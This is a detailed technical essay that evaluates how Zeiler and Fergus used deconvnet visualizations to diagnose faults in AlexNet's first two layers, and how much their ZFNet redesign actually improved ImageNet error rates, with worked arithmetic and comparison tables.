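Nie and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet partly recover the input image. Their theory starts with one layer of many random filters, each covering a small patch, and random weights above it. A filter responds to a patch only if it resembles the patch at least slightly. When the responding filters are added together, their random differences tend to cancel and the resemblance remains, so the sum approaches the patch. The backward ReLU is necessary because it removes negative multipliers, which would make the resemblance cancel too. With 3 × 3 × 3 filters, roughly 1,000 are enough to keep the error below 0.1. The result holds for guided backpropagation, which uses only the filters that responded, and approximately for the deconvnet when max pooling supplies switches. Trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges,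 so a trained network recovers only part of the image.

The argument is weakest where it extends to trained networks. Nie and colleagues assume that all units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer send nearly the same picture down. Their evidence is that the weights of two units have similar histograms, but two units can have the same weight values attached to different inputs. The assumption also concerns fully connected layers, whereas Zeiler and Fergus projected from convolutional ones.

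The experimental evidence is stronger. For 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random and measured the pixel distance between the pictures for the two class scores. In both a trained and a random VGG-16, the distance was much smaller for the deconvnet than for the gradient. They also altered a panda photograph very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient picture changed significantly, but the deconvnet picture stayed almost the same.

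Their result for the gradient differs from that of Mahendran and Vedaldi, who saw little change in gradient pictures when they swapped units. The methods of comparison may explain the difference. Two noisy pictures can look alike to a viewer because both cover the same object, even when their pixels differ greatly. Both groups found little change in the deconvnet pictures.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer and working down. They found that several methods, including the deconvnet, produced pictures that did not depend on the weights of later layers. Like Nie and colleagues, they attribute this to the ReLU on the downward signal. They suggest the problem went unnoticed partly because most ImageNet images contain objects of only one class. A picture that outlines the dog looks like a good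 explanation of the label "dog", even if the label "teapot" would have produced the same outline. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists this lack of class discrimination as a standard limitation of the deconvnet and guided backpropagation.

### Which uses survive

Projections from the last layers are poor explanations of why a network chose a label. But Zeiler and Fergus mostly used projections to describe feature maps in convolutional layers, starting from photographs that strongly excited those maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi acknowledge that such a photograph already represents the unit before the downward pass begins. Its switches therefore describe the unit indirectly, and much of what a viewer learns from the projection is true of the unit. However, this advantage comes from selecting the photographs, and a plain crop shares it, so the projection has to add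 something that the crop lacks.

The grass map is the best evidence that the picture can reflect the unit. All nine patches contain foreground objects with outlines, yet the projections show the grass. If the picture depended only on the photograph, the objects should have appeared too, unless they lay near the edges of the patches, where projections fade. Projecting a different layer-5 map from the same nine photographs would settle the question. If the grass appeared again, it would be coming from the photographs. Zeiler and Fergus do not report this control, which would have required only nine extra downward passes.

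Comparing nine projections also helps show what a map responds to. Each photograph has its own switches, so a detail that appears in only one of the nine, such as the exact curve of an ear, probably comes from that photograph. A pattern common to all nine comes either from the unit's weights or from something the photographs share. Since the photographs were selected because they excite the same map, the pattern is a reasonable guess about what the map responds to in either case. A researcher cannot separate the two kinds of detail using a single projection. Gradient ascent from random noise produces a picture of the unit without using a photograph, and Mahendran and Vedaldi consider it free of this problem.

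The objection is weakest for shallow layers. Switches can move a piece of the picture but cannot change which filter produces it, so the piece's colour, stripe width and orientation come from the network's weights. In AlexNet, a layer-2 projection passes through only one set of switches, and each switch can move a copy of a first-layer filter by at most 4 pixels from the centre of its window. A layer-5 projection passes through two sets, which together can move a piece by up to 12 pixels, enough to line up many small pieces with the outline of a real object. Springenberg and colleagues also obtained pictures from their network's first three layers without using an image, which suggests that shallow units have patterns of their own.

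Zeiler and Fergus reported faults in AlexNet's first two layers. First-layer filters can be viewed without projection, and little of the texture in layer-2 projections comes from the photograph. The main criticisms of the method therefore apply much less to the pictures that motivated the redesign than to those from higher layers, such as the dog faces and keyboards.

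## The faults found in AlexNet's first two layers

Zeiler and Fergus criticized AlexNet's first layer for the patterns in its filters and its second layer for false patterns in the projections. They needed a deconvnet only for the second criticism. Pictures of the first-layer filters also showed that some were dead and that, in Zeiler and Fergus's own training, a few grew far too large.

### Missing frequencies in the first layer

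Zeiler and Fergus describe AlexNet's first-layer filters as "a mix of extremely high and low frequency information", with little in between. Frequency here means the number of light-dark cycles per pixel. The finest stripes a pixel grid can show repeat every 2 pixels, one light and one dark. The widest full cycle that fits in an 11-pixel filter is 11 pixels long, and a filter that is a plain coloured blob responds to even slower changes.

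A layer with such a gap can fail to distinguish stripes from uniform grey. Suppose it has only a coarse filter, (1, 1, 1, 1), and a fine one, (1, −1, 1, −1). The pixels 9, 9, 1, 1, 9, 9, 1, 1 form stripes with 4 pixels per cycle. At every position, the coarse filter gives 20 and the fine one gives 0. A grey row of 5s gives the same responses, so later layers cannot tell the two patterns apart. A filter of intermediate frequency, (1, 1, −1, −1), gives 16, 0, −16 and 0 in turn on the stripes and always 0 on the grey.

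AlexNet's gap cannot be this complete, because it has 96 filters and each also responds weakly to frequencies near its own. Zeiler and Fergus judged the coverage by eye and do not report a Fourier transform of each filter, which would have measured it. In his thesis, dated two months later, Zeiler examined a first layer with AlexNet's filter size and stride. He found the "Gabors and low-frequency color" he expected and did not mention a gap. (Gabors are striped patches that fade towards their edges.) The gap is therefore probably a matter of degree, and people could disagree about whether it is a fault.

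Zeiler and Fergus also do not explain why the gap arose or why narrower filters should close it. A 7-pixel-wide filter cannot fit a full cycle of stripes longer than 7 pixels, which rules out some of the coarsest stripes but does not guarantee that the network will learn filters for the middle frequencies.

### Filters that grew too large

While training their own network, Zeiler and Fergus saw that a few first-layer filters dominated the others. They did not report this problem in AlexNet.

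"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" gives the input range as about −128 to 128, which makes large weight changes likely. The slope of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight is a pixel value times the gradient at the filter's output, summed over positions. For the same gradient, a pixel value of 100 therefore contributes 100 times as much as a value of 1.

Growth in one layer's weights can also speed up growth in the other's. In the simplest case, a pixel x passes through a first-layer weight w₁ and a second-layer weight w₂, giving w₂w₁x. The slope of this output with respect to w₂ is w₁x. If x is 100, raising w₁ from 0.01 to 0.1 raises that slope from 1 to 10, so w₂ changes ten times as fast. A larger w₂ then raises the slope with respect to w₁. As long as a larger output lowers the loss, a filter that starts with slightly larger weights can grow faster than the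 rest.

The remedy was a limit on the root-mean-square (RMS) weight of each filter in the convolutional layers. For a filter with n weights:

RMS = √((w₁² + … + w_n²)/n)

If RMS > 0.1, multiply every weight by 0.1/RMS.

A first-layer filter in ZFNet has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, so at the RMS limit of 0.1 its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) is 0.1 × √147 ≈ 1.21. A filter with an RMS of 0.25 has a norm of 3.03, so the rule multiplies each weight by 0.4. This keeps the filter's pattern but reduces its responses before the bias to 40% of their former size.

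The limit leaves plenty of room for learning. Zeiler says in his thesis that the initial weights were random with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a new filter has an RMS of about 0.01 and can grow tenfold before the limit applies. The November 2013 paper gives 0.01 as the starting value of every weight, which cannot be literally true because filters with identical weights would receive identical updates and never become different.

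The rule limits a filter's RMS, not its norm, so larger filters can have larger norms. An 11-by-11 colour filter could have a norm of up to 1.91, and one of ZFNet's second-layer filters, with 5 × 5 × 96 = 2,400 weights, could have a norm of up to 4.90. Zeiler and Fergus call the rescaling crucial, especially in the first layer, but do not give an error rate without it.

### How filters die

Zeiler and Fergus write that ZFNet's smaller stride and filters gave it "fewer 'dead' features" than AlexNet, but they don't define the term or count the dead filters in either network. A picture of a filter can show that it has no clear pattern, but not whether it ever responds, because that also depends on its bias and the input images. They could have found out by running the validation images through both networks and counting the feature maps that stayed at zero.

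A filter can die when its responses are negative everywhere in every training image. Backpropagation then gives its weights and bias no gradient. In AlexNet, weight decay still shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so the filter fades. A dead filter in a higher layer may recover when the layers below it change, but a first-layer filter cannot recover this way because its only input is the training photographs, which stay the same.

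In the first layer, this kind of death depends on the bias. Training subtracts the average image, so pixel values are spread around zero. If a patch gives −6 before the bias is added, the same patch with light and dark swapped gives 6. Photographs contain edges of both kinds, so a filter with a bias of 0 would respond to some of them. With a bias of −10, both values would fall below zero and the filter would output 0 for both patches. One large training step could push the bias that low, because a single bias serves all 3,025 positions in one of AlexNet's first-layer maps and its gradient sums the contributions from all of them.

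A dominating filter might also slow its neighbours' learning through normalization. In Krizhevsky and colleagues' formula, a neighbouring response of 10,000 raises the divisor from about 1.7 to about 1,000. This shrinks the gradient reaching the weaker filter at those positions by a factor of roughly 600. The weaker filter could then stay close to its random starting pattern and look dead when visualized.

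This explanation is an inference. ZFNet's training rescaled filters, but Krizhevsky and colleagues describe no such step. If dominance was causing dead filters, the rescaling may account for some of the improvement that Zeiler and Fergus attribute to filter size and stride.

### False stripes in the second layer

Zeiler and Fergus saw what they took to be aliasing in AlexNet's layer-2 projections, and they blamed the first layer's stride of 4. They saw no such artifacts in ZFNet's projections. Aliasing is easiest to understand using a pattern of stripes whose brightness rises and falls in a smooth wave.

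If an image has stripes with 5 pixels per cycle, a filter with a stride of 4 samples the wave at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, where its height is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The sequence repeats from pixel 20. Stripes with 20 pixels per cycle produce the same five values, so in the filter's feature map the fine stripes look like stripes four times as wide.

At a stride of 2, the fine stripes give 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31 and −0.81, while the 20-pixel stripes give 1, 0.81, 0.31, −0.31 and −0.81. The two sequences differ, and the fine stripes keep their period of 5 pixels.

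*Aliasing in Convnets* (Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues, 2025) explains that two waves give the same samples if their frequencies differ by a multiple of the sampling rate. A stride of 4 takes one sample every 4 pixels, a rate of 1/4 per pixel. A wave with a period of 5 pixels therefore gives the same samples as one with a period of 20 pixels, because 1/5 − 1/4 = −1/20. To keep its period, a wave needs more than two samples per cycle, so the period must be longer than 8 pixels at a stride of 4 and longer than 4 pixels at a stride of 2.

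| True period | Apparent period at stride 4 | Apparent period at stride 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 12 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 5 pixels | 20 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 6 pixels | 12 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 10 pixels | 10 pixels | 10 pixels |

The smaller stride therefore prevents aliasing for stripes with between 4 and 8 pixels per cycle, but finer ones still alias. The problem is worse in images because they have two dimensions. According to the formula in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021), keeping every r-th value along both axes merges r² frequencies into one, so a stride of 4 merges 16 frequencies and a stride of 2 merges 4.

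A filter can prevent aliasing by smoothing away fine stripes before the stride skips over them. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) suggests that networks may learn this smoothing if their filters are wide enough. But a filter that detects 5-pixel stripes has to let them through, so its responses also rise and fall every 5 pixels. AlexNet's coarse filters are therefore fairly safe from aliasing, while its many high-frequency filters are most at risk. Narrower filters also have less room for smoothing, so the redesign's smaller filters slightly offset the benefit of its shorter stride.

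### New frequencies from ReLU and pooling

Even a photograph without fine stripes can cause aliasing, because the ReLU adds frequencies. The ReLU acts on each value separately, so sampling before it gives the same result as sampling after it, as Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) point out in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*. The frequencies it adds therefore behave as if they had been present before the sampling.

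A smooth wave with a period of 20 pixels can be sampled at a stride of 4 without aliasing. A ReLU cuts off the wave's negative half, leaving sharp corners that add waves with shorter periods. One of these has a period of 5 pixels and is about a twelfth as strong as the 20-pixel wave. At a stride of 4, it looks like a 20-pixel wave and distorts the original. According to Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, a ReLU can add arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite sampling rate removes the problem completely.

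Chaman and Dokmanić explain how this makes a network sensitive to small shifts. For a 16-pixel wave sampled at a stride of 2, the eight samples add up to 0 wherever the wave starts. After a ReLU, the total is 2.41, but it becomes 2.61 if the wave moves by one pixel. Chaman and Dokmanić attribute the change partly to the ReLU's cutoff at zero, since the shift changes which samples are positive.

Pooling then samples the maps again. Ribeiro and Schön, like Chaman and Dokmanić, treat max pooling as taking the maximum at every position and then skipping some positions. After the first pooling step, neighbouring values are 8 input pixels apart in AlexNet and 4 in ZFNet.

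For the 5-pixel stripes, AlexNet's rectified responses repeat the sequence 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31. Pooling over windows of three, moved two positions at a time, gives the repeating sequence 1, 0.31, 1, 0.31, 1. ZFNet's responses repeat 1, 0, 0.31, 0.31, 0, and pooling them gives the same sequence as in AlexNet. The pooled sequence repeats every 40 pixels in AlexNet and every 20 in ZFNet. ZFNet's first convolution preserves the 5-pixel period, but its pooling loses it.

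The switches carry the effect into the projections. Suppose a layer-2 unit sends equally strong positive signals to every pooled position in this map. In AlexNet, unpooling then places copies of the first-layer filter at pixels 0, 16, 20, 24, 40, 56, 60 and 64. The copies at 0 and 40 are twice as strong because two windows share those maxima. The copies cluster about every 20 pixels, which is the false period. In ZFNet, neighboring copies are never more than 6 pixels apart, although a double-strength copy still appears every 20 pixels.

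Aliasing in the forward pass can therefore produce a coarse pattern in a projection, which supports Zeiler and Fergus's diagnosis. But ZFNet's projections are cleaner than the signal its second layer receives, because the deconvnet uses the recorded location of each maximum, while the second layer gets only the pooled values. A projection without visible artifacts does not prove that the network is free of aliasing.

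### How information can survive aliasing

If one map does not distinguish 5-pixel stripes from 20-pixel stripes, the network can still tell them apart using the map from a coarser filter, which responds to the 20-pixel stripes and hardly at all to the 5-pixel ones.

Two filters of width 2 at a stride of 2 can together keep all the information in their input, though neither can alone. The filter (1, 1) adds each pair of pixels, and (1, −1) subtracts the second from the first. Pixels of 7 and 3 give responses of 10 and 4. Half the sum of the responses is 7 and half their difference is 3, which restores the pixels.

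Haider and colleagues state the general condition as:

A‖x‖² ≤ ‖Θx‖² ≤ B‖x‖²

Here x is the input, Θx is the list of the layer's responses, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. If the inequality holds for every input, with A greater than 0 and B finite, the input can be recovered from the responses. In the two-filter example, A and B are both 2, because (a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²). A layer can meet the condition even if some aliasing remains. The proofs cover only the linear part of a layer with one-dimensional filters, so they are only a guide for AlexNet.

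AlexNet's first layer has enough responses to meet such a condition, since it turns 150,528 pixel values into 290,400 responses, nearly two per pixel value. But the filters also have to differ enough from one another. If few of them respond to the middle frequencies and others are dead, A will be small, and some patterns in the photograph will barely affect the responses. The faults in the first-layer filters could therefore make the aliasing more harmful.

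The ReLU and pooling also discard information that the filters keep. In the two-filter example, pixels of 3 and 7 give 10 and −4. The ReLU turns −4 into 0, so the result is the same as for two pixels of 5. AlexNet's pooling leaves 96 maps of 27 by 27, or 69,984 values, which is fewer than half as many as the photograph has, while ZFNet's leaves 290,400. These counts fit Zeiler and Fergus's statement that the new design "retains much more information" in its first two layers. But Zeiler and Fergus did not measure the information, and more values do not guarantee more information.

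Ribeiro and Schön tested whether networks can work around aliasing. They trained networks to identify the frequency of 32-by-32-pixel wave patterns, with 400 frequencies to choose from. A 20-layer ResNet, a later type of convolutional network, was right 99.2% of the time on noisy patterns, even though more than half of the frequency components in its maps were aliased after downsampling. Adding filters to each layer helped with noisy patterns, while adding layers did not.

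They also examined a 34-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet and found aliasing in roughly half of the components. In most of these, several frequencies had merged, which is harder to undo than one frequency appearing in the wrong place. The amount of aliasing was almost the same for images the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. Aliasing by itself is therefore weak evidence that AlexNet was making avoidable errors.

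### A pattern from the projection itself

The artifacts in AlexNet's layer-2 pictures may also come partly from the deconvnet. The last step of a projection places copies of AlexNet's 11-pixel filters 4 pixels apart. Since 11 is not a multiple of 4, the copies overlap unevenly. Along a row, three of every four pixels lie under three copies and the fourth lies under two. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so each pixel lies under 4, 6 or 9 copies.

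| Network | Filter width and stride | Copies over a pixel along one axis | Copies in two dimensions | Largest divided by smallest | Pattern repeats every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11 and 4 | 2 or 3 | 4, 6 or 9 | 2.25 | 4 pixels |
| ZFNet | 7 and 2 | 3 or 4 | 9, 12 or 16 | 1.78 | 2 pixels |

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images to this kind of overlap, which occurs whenever the filter width is not divisible by the stride. The patterns appeared even in untrained networks with random weights. Replacing transposed convolution with ordinary enlargement followed by convolution removed them.

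Odena and colleagues found similar patterns in the gradients of strided layers. In one experiment, a network was trained to generate images using the gradients of a second network that scored them. When the second network's first layer had a stride of 2, the images had strong artifacts that repeated every 2 pixels. With an ordinary first layer, the artifacts were very mild.

The deconvnet uses the same filtering step as backpropagation, so its projections should be prone to the same fault. This is an inference, because Odena and colleagues did not study deconvnet projections. If it is right, AlexNet's projections would contain a stronger and coarser pattern than ZFNet's even if neither network had any aliasing in its forward pass.

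The counts in the table assume an equally strong signal at every position, but in a real projection, unpooling leaves most positions at zero. If every switch pointed to the same place in its window, AlexNet's copies would be 8 pixels apart, and each pixel would lie under one or two of them along each axis. The spacing is less regular in practice because the switches vary.

The effect of the overlap also depends on the filters. A filter that fades towards its edges adds little where the extra overlap occurs, and the light and dark parts of a striped filter can cancel out. But Odena and colleagues found that networks struggle to learn weights that balance the overlap completely. They also attribute a less regular fine pattern in gradients to max pooling.

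File compression is a weaker explanation. In the 2014 version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus warn that their main figure of ZFNet's features contains compression artifacts caused by a 30-megabyte limit on submissions. But compression would probably affect pictures of both networks, so it does not easily explain why only AlexNet's looked faulty.

The period of the artifacts could help determine whether aliasing or uneven overlap caused them. The period of false stripes from aliasing depends on the photograph. At a stride of 4, 5-pixel stripes would appear as 20-pixel ones, and 6-pixel stripes as 12-pixel ones. Uneven overlap would repeat every 4 pixels, or a multiple of 4 after unpooling, whatever the photograph showed. Blurring the photograph would be another test, because it would remove the fine stripes that cause aliasing without changing how the filter copies overlap. Zeiler and Fergus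 report neither test, and a stride of 2 should produce cleaner visualizations under either explanation. The cause matters for the redesign because aliasing in the forward pass affects the higher layers and could cause wrong labels, while uneven overlap affects only the visualization.

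## How ZFNet differs from AlexNet and what it gained

Zeiler and Fergus narrowed AlexNet's first-layer filters from 11 pixels to 7 and reduced their stride from 4 to 2 to fix faults they saw in visualizations of the network. The redesigned network had a top-5 error of 16.5% on the validation images, compared with 18.1% for their own copy of AlexNet. But the two networks also differ in other ways, and an earlier version of the project had already reached 16.4% by widening the middle layers and leaving AlexNet's first layer unchanged, so it is hard to say how much of the 1.6-point gain came from fixing those faults.

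### Layer sizes

The table compares the two networks up to the last pooling step. An entry of 5 × 5 × 48 means a filter 5 positions wide and 5 high that takes input from 48 feature maps. Every pooling step has a stride of 2.

| Layer | AlexNet filters | AlexNet map width | ZFNet filters | ZFNet map width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 of 11 × 11 × 3, stride 4 | 55 | 96 of 7 × 7 × 3, stride 2 | 110 |
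| Pooling | | 27 | | 55 |
| 2 | 256 of 5 × 5 × 48, stride 1 | 27 | 256 of 5 × 5 × 96, stride 2 | 26 |
| Pooling | | 13 | | 13 |
| 3 | 384 of 3 × 3 × 256, stride 1 | 13 | 384 of 3 × 3 × 256, stride 1 | 13 |
| 4 | 384 of 3 × 3 × 192, stride 1 | 13 | 384 of 3 × 3 × 384, stride 1 | 13 |
| 5 | 256 of 3 × 3 × 192, stride 1 | 13 | 256 of 3 × 3 × 384, stride 1 | 13 |
| Pooling | | 6 | | 6 |

After the last pooling step, both networks have two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each (layers 6 and 7) and an output layer with one unit per class.

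In Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 diagram, ZFNet's first feature map is 110 units wide, but the usual formula gives (224 − 7)/2 + 1 = 109.5. One pixel of padding on each side of the image would give 110.5, which rounds down to 110. Zeiler and Fergus do not mention padding, so this explanation is a guess.

Zeiler and Fergus list only the two changes to the first layer when they explain their remedy. In their 2014 results section, they also mention that layer 2 has a stride of 2, whereas AlexNet's has a stride of 1. This cancels the finer spacing from the first layer, so both networks have 13-by-13 maps after layer 2, and all their later maps match in width. ZFNet therefore has a finer grid only in layer 1 and in the input to layer 2.

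Zeiler and Fergus don't explain the extra stride, but it probably serves to reduce computation and the number of weights. With a stride of 1 and enough padding to keep layer 2's maps 55 units wide, layers 3 to 5 would have 27-by-27 maps. The convolutional layers would then need nearly four times as many multiplications as ZFNet's, and the first fully connected layer would need 177 million weights instead of 38 million.

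### Denser connections

AlexNet's split across two GPUs restricts the connections in layers 2, 4 and 5, not in layers 3, 4 and 5 as Zeiler and Fergus wrote. Zeiler repeated the error in his thesis, but Krizhevsky and colleagues confirmed layers 2, 4 and 5 when they republished their paper in 2017.

ZFNet ran on one GPU, so it did not need the split. Zeiler and Fergus write that they replaced the restricted connections in layers 3, 4 and 5 with dense ones, in which every filter takes input from every map in the layer below. They apparently thought AlexNet's second layer was already dense, so ZFNet's is presumably dense too, and the table is based on that assumption. Each filter in layers 2, 4 and 5 then has twice as many weights as its counterpart in AlexNet.

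### Computation per image

The cost of a convolutional layer is usually counted in multiply-adds, where one multiply-add multiplies a weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. Each response takes one multiply-add per weight in the filter, so:

multiply-adds = map width² × number of filters × weights per filter

AlexNet's first layer needs 55² × 96 × 363 ≈ 105 million multiplications. The table gives each layer's count in millions. The middle column is for a hypothetical AlexNet with dense connections and no other changes.

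| Layer | AlexNet | AlexNet with dense connections | ZFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 105 | 171 |
| 2 | 224 | 448 | 415 |
| 3 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 112 | 224 | 224 |
| 5 | 75 | 150 | 150 |
| Total before rounding | 666 | 1,077 | 1,109 |

ZFNet needs about 1.11 billion multiply-adds, 67% more than AlexNet's 0.67 billion. The denser connections add 411 million, while the new filter width and strides add only 33 million. The first layer has four times as many positions as before, but each of its filters has 147 weights instead of 363. Layer 2 needs slightly fewer multiply-adds because its maps are 26 units wide instead of 27.

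The fully connected layers add another 59 million multiply-adds to each network, bringing the totals to 724 million for AlexNet and 1,168 million for ZFNet. As a rough check, Krizhevsky and colleagues reported 630 million connections for AlexNet in a 2012 slide presentation, 13% below the 724 million counted here. The two networks have nearly the same number of weights, about 61 million in AlexNet and 62 million in ZFNet, because most of the weights are in the fully connected layers.

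### Training

Zeiler and Fergus trained ZFNet for 70 epochs, which took about 12 days on one Nvidia GTX 580 graphics card. AlexNet took five to six days on two of the same cards, so the two networks used similar amounts of GPU time.

ZFNet's training mostly followed AlexNet's, with the same batch size and momentum (the share of the previous step added to each new one). Its learning rate started at 0.01. Both networks used dropout in layers 6 and 7, giving each unit a 50% chance of being switched off for any given training image. This discourages a network from memorizing its training images, because no unit can depend on a particular other unit being present.

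The two groups varied the training images differently. Krizhevsky and colleagues took 224-pixel crops from random places in each 256-pixel image, mirrored some of them and slightly altered their colours. They count 2,048 possible crops and reflections per image. Zeiler and Fergus describe using ten crops per image, taken from the centre and the four corners, each with and without mirroring. They do not mention altering the colours.

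These differences seem to matter little overall. The copy of AlexNet that Zeiler and Fergus trained had a top-5 error of 18.1%, compared with the published 18.2%, a difference of about 50 images in 50,000. The copy is also the better baseline for ZFNet, because the same people trained both networks with software derived from AlexNet's.

### Error rates

The table gives the main results from the 2014 version of Zeiler and Fergus's paper. The wide network is ZFNet with 512, 1,024 and 512 feature maps in layers 3, 4 and 5, instead of 384, 384 and 256. All the networks in the table learned only from the 2012 training images.

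| Model | Top-1 error, validation | Top-5 error, validation | Top-5 error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as published | 40.7% | 18.2% | not given |
| AlexNet, copy by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% | not given |
| ZFNet | 38.4% | 16.5% | not given |
| Wide ZFNet | 37.5% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Five AlexNets, averaged | 38.1% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Five ZFNets, averaged | 36.7% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
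| Five ZFNets and one wide ZFNet, averaged | 36.0% | 14.7% | 14.8% |

ZFNet made about 800 fewer errors than the AlexNet copy on the 50,000 validation images, a 1.6-point advantage that removes roughly one in eleven of the copy's errors. The standard error for an error rate near 17% is √(0.17 × 0.83/50,000), or about 0.17 percentage points, so the gap is too big to be an accident of which images are in the set. The random starting weights also affect the error rate, and Zeiler and Fergus do not report how much it varies between training runs.

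Zeiler and Fergus used the validation images to decide when to lower the learning rate, which could have made the validation errors misleadingly low. This effect was probably small, because the errors were nearly the same on the test images, whose labels they did not have. The wide network's error was 16.1% on the test images and 16.0% on the validation images, and the five-network average had the same error on both.

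The text of the 2014 version describes ZFNet's 1.7-point lead over a single AlexNet as a test result, but its table has no test figure for either network. The lead is the difference between their validation errors, 16.5% for ZFNet and 18.2% for AlexNet. The text also reports a 1.6-point improvement from combining models, but this compares six networks, one of them wide, with five AlexNets. Five ordinary ZFNets improved on five AlexNets by 1.1 points.

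Averaging therefore reduces ZFNet's advantage from about 1.7 points to 1.1. Averaging also lowers the error about as much as the redesign does. Five AlexNets averaged together had an error of 16.4%, almost the same as one ZFNet, although running five networks takes five times as much computation as running one.

ZFNet's features also transferred well to Caltech-256. With layers 1 to 7 fixed and only a new softmax classifier trained on 60 images per class, the network reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the best earlier method. Most of this advantage probably comes from training on ImageNet rather than from the redesign, since another ImageNet-trained network, used by Donahue et al., scored almost as high as ZFNet on Caltech-101 (86.1% versus 86.5%).

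### Removing and resizing layers

Zeiler and Fergus also removed or resized layers in their AlexNet copy and in ZFNet, and trained each variant from scratch.

| Network | Top-1 error, training | Top-1 error, validation | Top-5 error, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet copy | 35.1% | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| without layers 3 and 4 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 22.1% |
| without layer 7 | 27.4% | 40.0% | 18.4% |
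| without layers 6 and 7 | 27.4% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 71.1% | 71.3% | 50.1% |
| 2,048 units in layers 6 and 7 | 40.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| 8,192 units in layers 6 and 7 | 26.8% | 40.0% | 18.1% |
| ZFNet | 33.1% | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| 2,048 units in layers 6 and 7 | 38.2% | 40.2% | 17.6% |
| 8,192 units in layers 6 and 7 | 22.0% | 38.8% | 17.0% |
| wide layers 3 to 5 | 18.8% | 37.5% | 16.0% |
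| wide layers 3 to 5, and 8,192 units in layers 6 and 7 | 10.0% | 38.3% | 16.9% |

Removing layers 6 and 7 raised the error from 18.1% to 22.4%, adding more than 2,000 errors on 50,000 images. Zeiler and Fergus call this "a slight increase in error", but "slight" is the wrong word. The 4.3-point rise is more than twice the gain from the redesign, which they say "significantly outperforms" AlexNet. The result is still surprising, as they write, because the remaining network has only about a fifth of AlexNet's weights.

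The network without layer 7 and the network without layers 6 and 7 have the same training error, although their validation errors differ by almost 5 points. This could be a coincidence, or one of the numbers may be a copying mistake.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded from the removals that overall depth matters more than any particular layer. Removing layers 3 and 4 raised the error by 4.0 points and removing layers 6 and 7 raised it by 4.3, but removing all four raised it by 32. The number of weights cannot explain the jump, since the network without layers 6 and 7 has roughly 12 million weights and the one without all four has roughly 10 million. The network without all four also has a training error of 71.1%, so it is not memorizing its training images. However, removing layers 3 and 4 also removes most of the weights in the convolutional layers. A four-layer network with wider convolutional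 layers would have been a better test of depth.

The resizing results show overfitting, in which a network improves on its training images but not on new ones. Doubling ZFNet's fully connected layers to 8,192 units lowered its training error from 33.1% to 22.0% but raised its top-5 validation error by 0.5 points. Widening layers 3 to 5 instead lowered the validation error by 0.5 points. Making both changes together lowered the training error to 10.0% but raised the validation error by 0.4 points.

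In ZFNet, doubling the size of the fully connected layers raised the error by as much as widening the middle layers lowered it. Halving the fully connected layers to 2,048 units raised the error by 1.1 points. These results don't match Zeiler and Fergus's description of the improvement from wider middle layers as "a useful gain" and their claim that the size of the fully connected layers "makes little difference".

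Zeiler and Fergus widened layers 3 to 5 based entirely on this trial-and-error study. None of the faults they saw in the visualizations of AlexNet's features indicated that these layers needed more feature maps.

### The first layer's share of the gain

ZFNet differs from the AlexNet copy in the first layer's filter width and stride and in the second layer's stride. Zeiler and Fergus did not train a network with only one of these changes, so their runs don't isolate the effect of the new first layer.

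The connections may also have changed. Zeiler and Fergus say their copy used AlexNet's exact architecture, which would include the split connections. But Zeiler writes in his thesis that "our models" have dense connections, in a description of training that seems to cover the copy too. If the copy was dense, it needed 1.08 billion multiply-adds and ZFNet needed 1.11 billion, so the extra computation can hardly explain the gain. If the copy was split, ZFNet had 67% more computation and twice as many inputs per filter in three layers, and either could have helped.

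An experiment by Krizhevsky and colleagues suggests how much extra computation can help. They compared AlexNet with a one-GPU version with half as many filters in layers 1 to 4. By the formula above, the smaller network needed half as many multiply-adds, and its top-5 error was 1.2 points higher. Adding filters is different from adding connections between existing filters, so this figure does not directly measure the effect of added connections. It shows that a larger network can gain about as much as ZFNet did without changing the first layer's filter width or stride.

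Rescaling overgrown filters is another possible cause. Zeiler's thesis reports the same result for the AlexNet copy, but its description of training does not mention rescaling, so the copy may have been trained without it.

The best evidence about the first layer comes from the main network in Zeiler's thesis. It had dense connections and the wide middle layers but kept AlexNet's 11-pixel filters and stride of 4, and its top-5 validation error was 16.4%. This result and the three above cover every combination of the designs for the first two layers and the middle layers.

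| First two layers | 384, 384 and 256 maps in layers 3 to 5 | 512, 1,024 and 512 maps in layers 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's filter widths and strides | 18.1% | 16.4% |
| ZFNet's filter widths and strides | 16.5% | 16.0% |

Redesigning the first two layers alone lowered the error by 1.6 points, and widening the middle layers alone lowered it by 1.7. Making both changes lowered it by 2.1 points, less than the 3.3 expected if the improvements were independent. The redesign lowered the error by only 0.4 points when the middle layers were already wide, and widening them lowered it by only 0.5 after the redesign.

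One explanation is that the effects of the two changes partly overlap. Both make it easier for the network to fit its training images, which helps less once the network starts to overfit. The training errors are consistent with this. Among the wide networks, the one with ZFNet's first two layers had a training error of 18.8%, compared with 28.7% for the one with AlexNet's, but its top-1 validation error was only 0.8 points lower.

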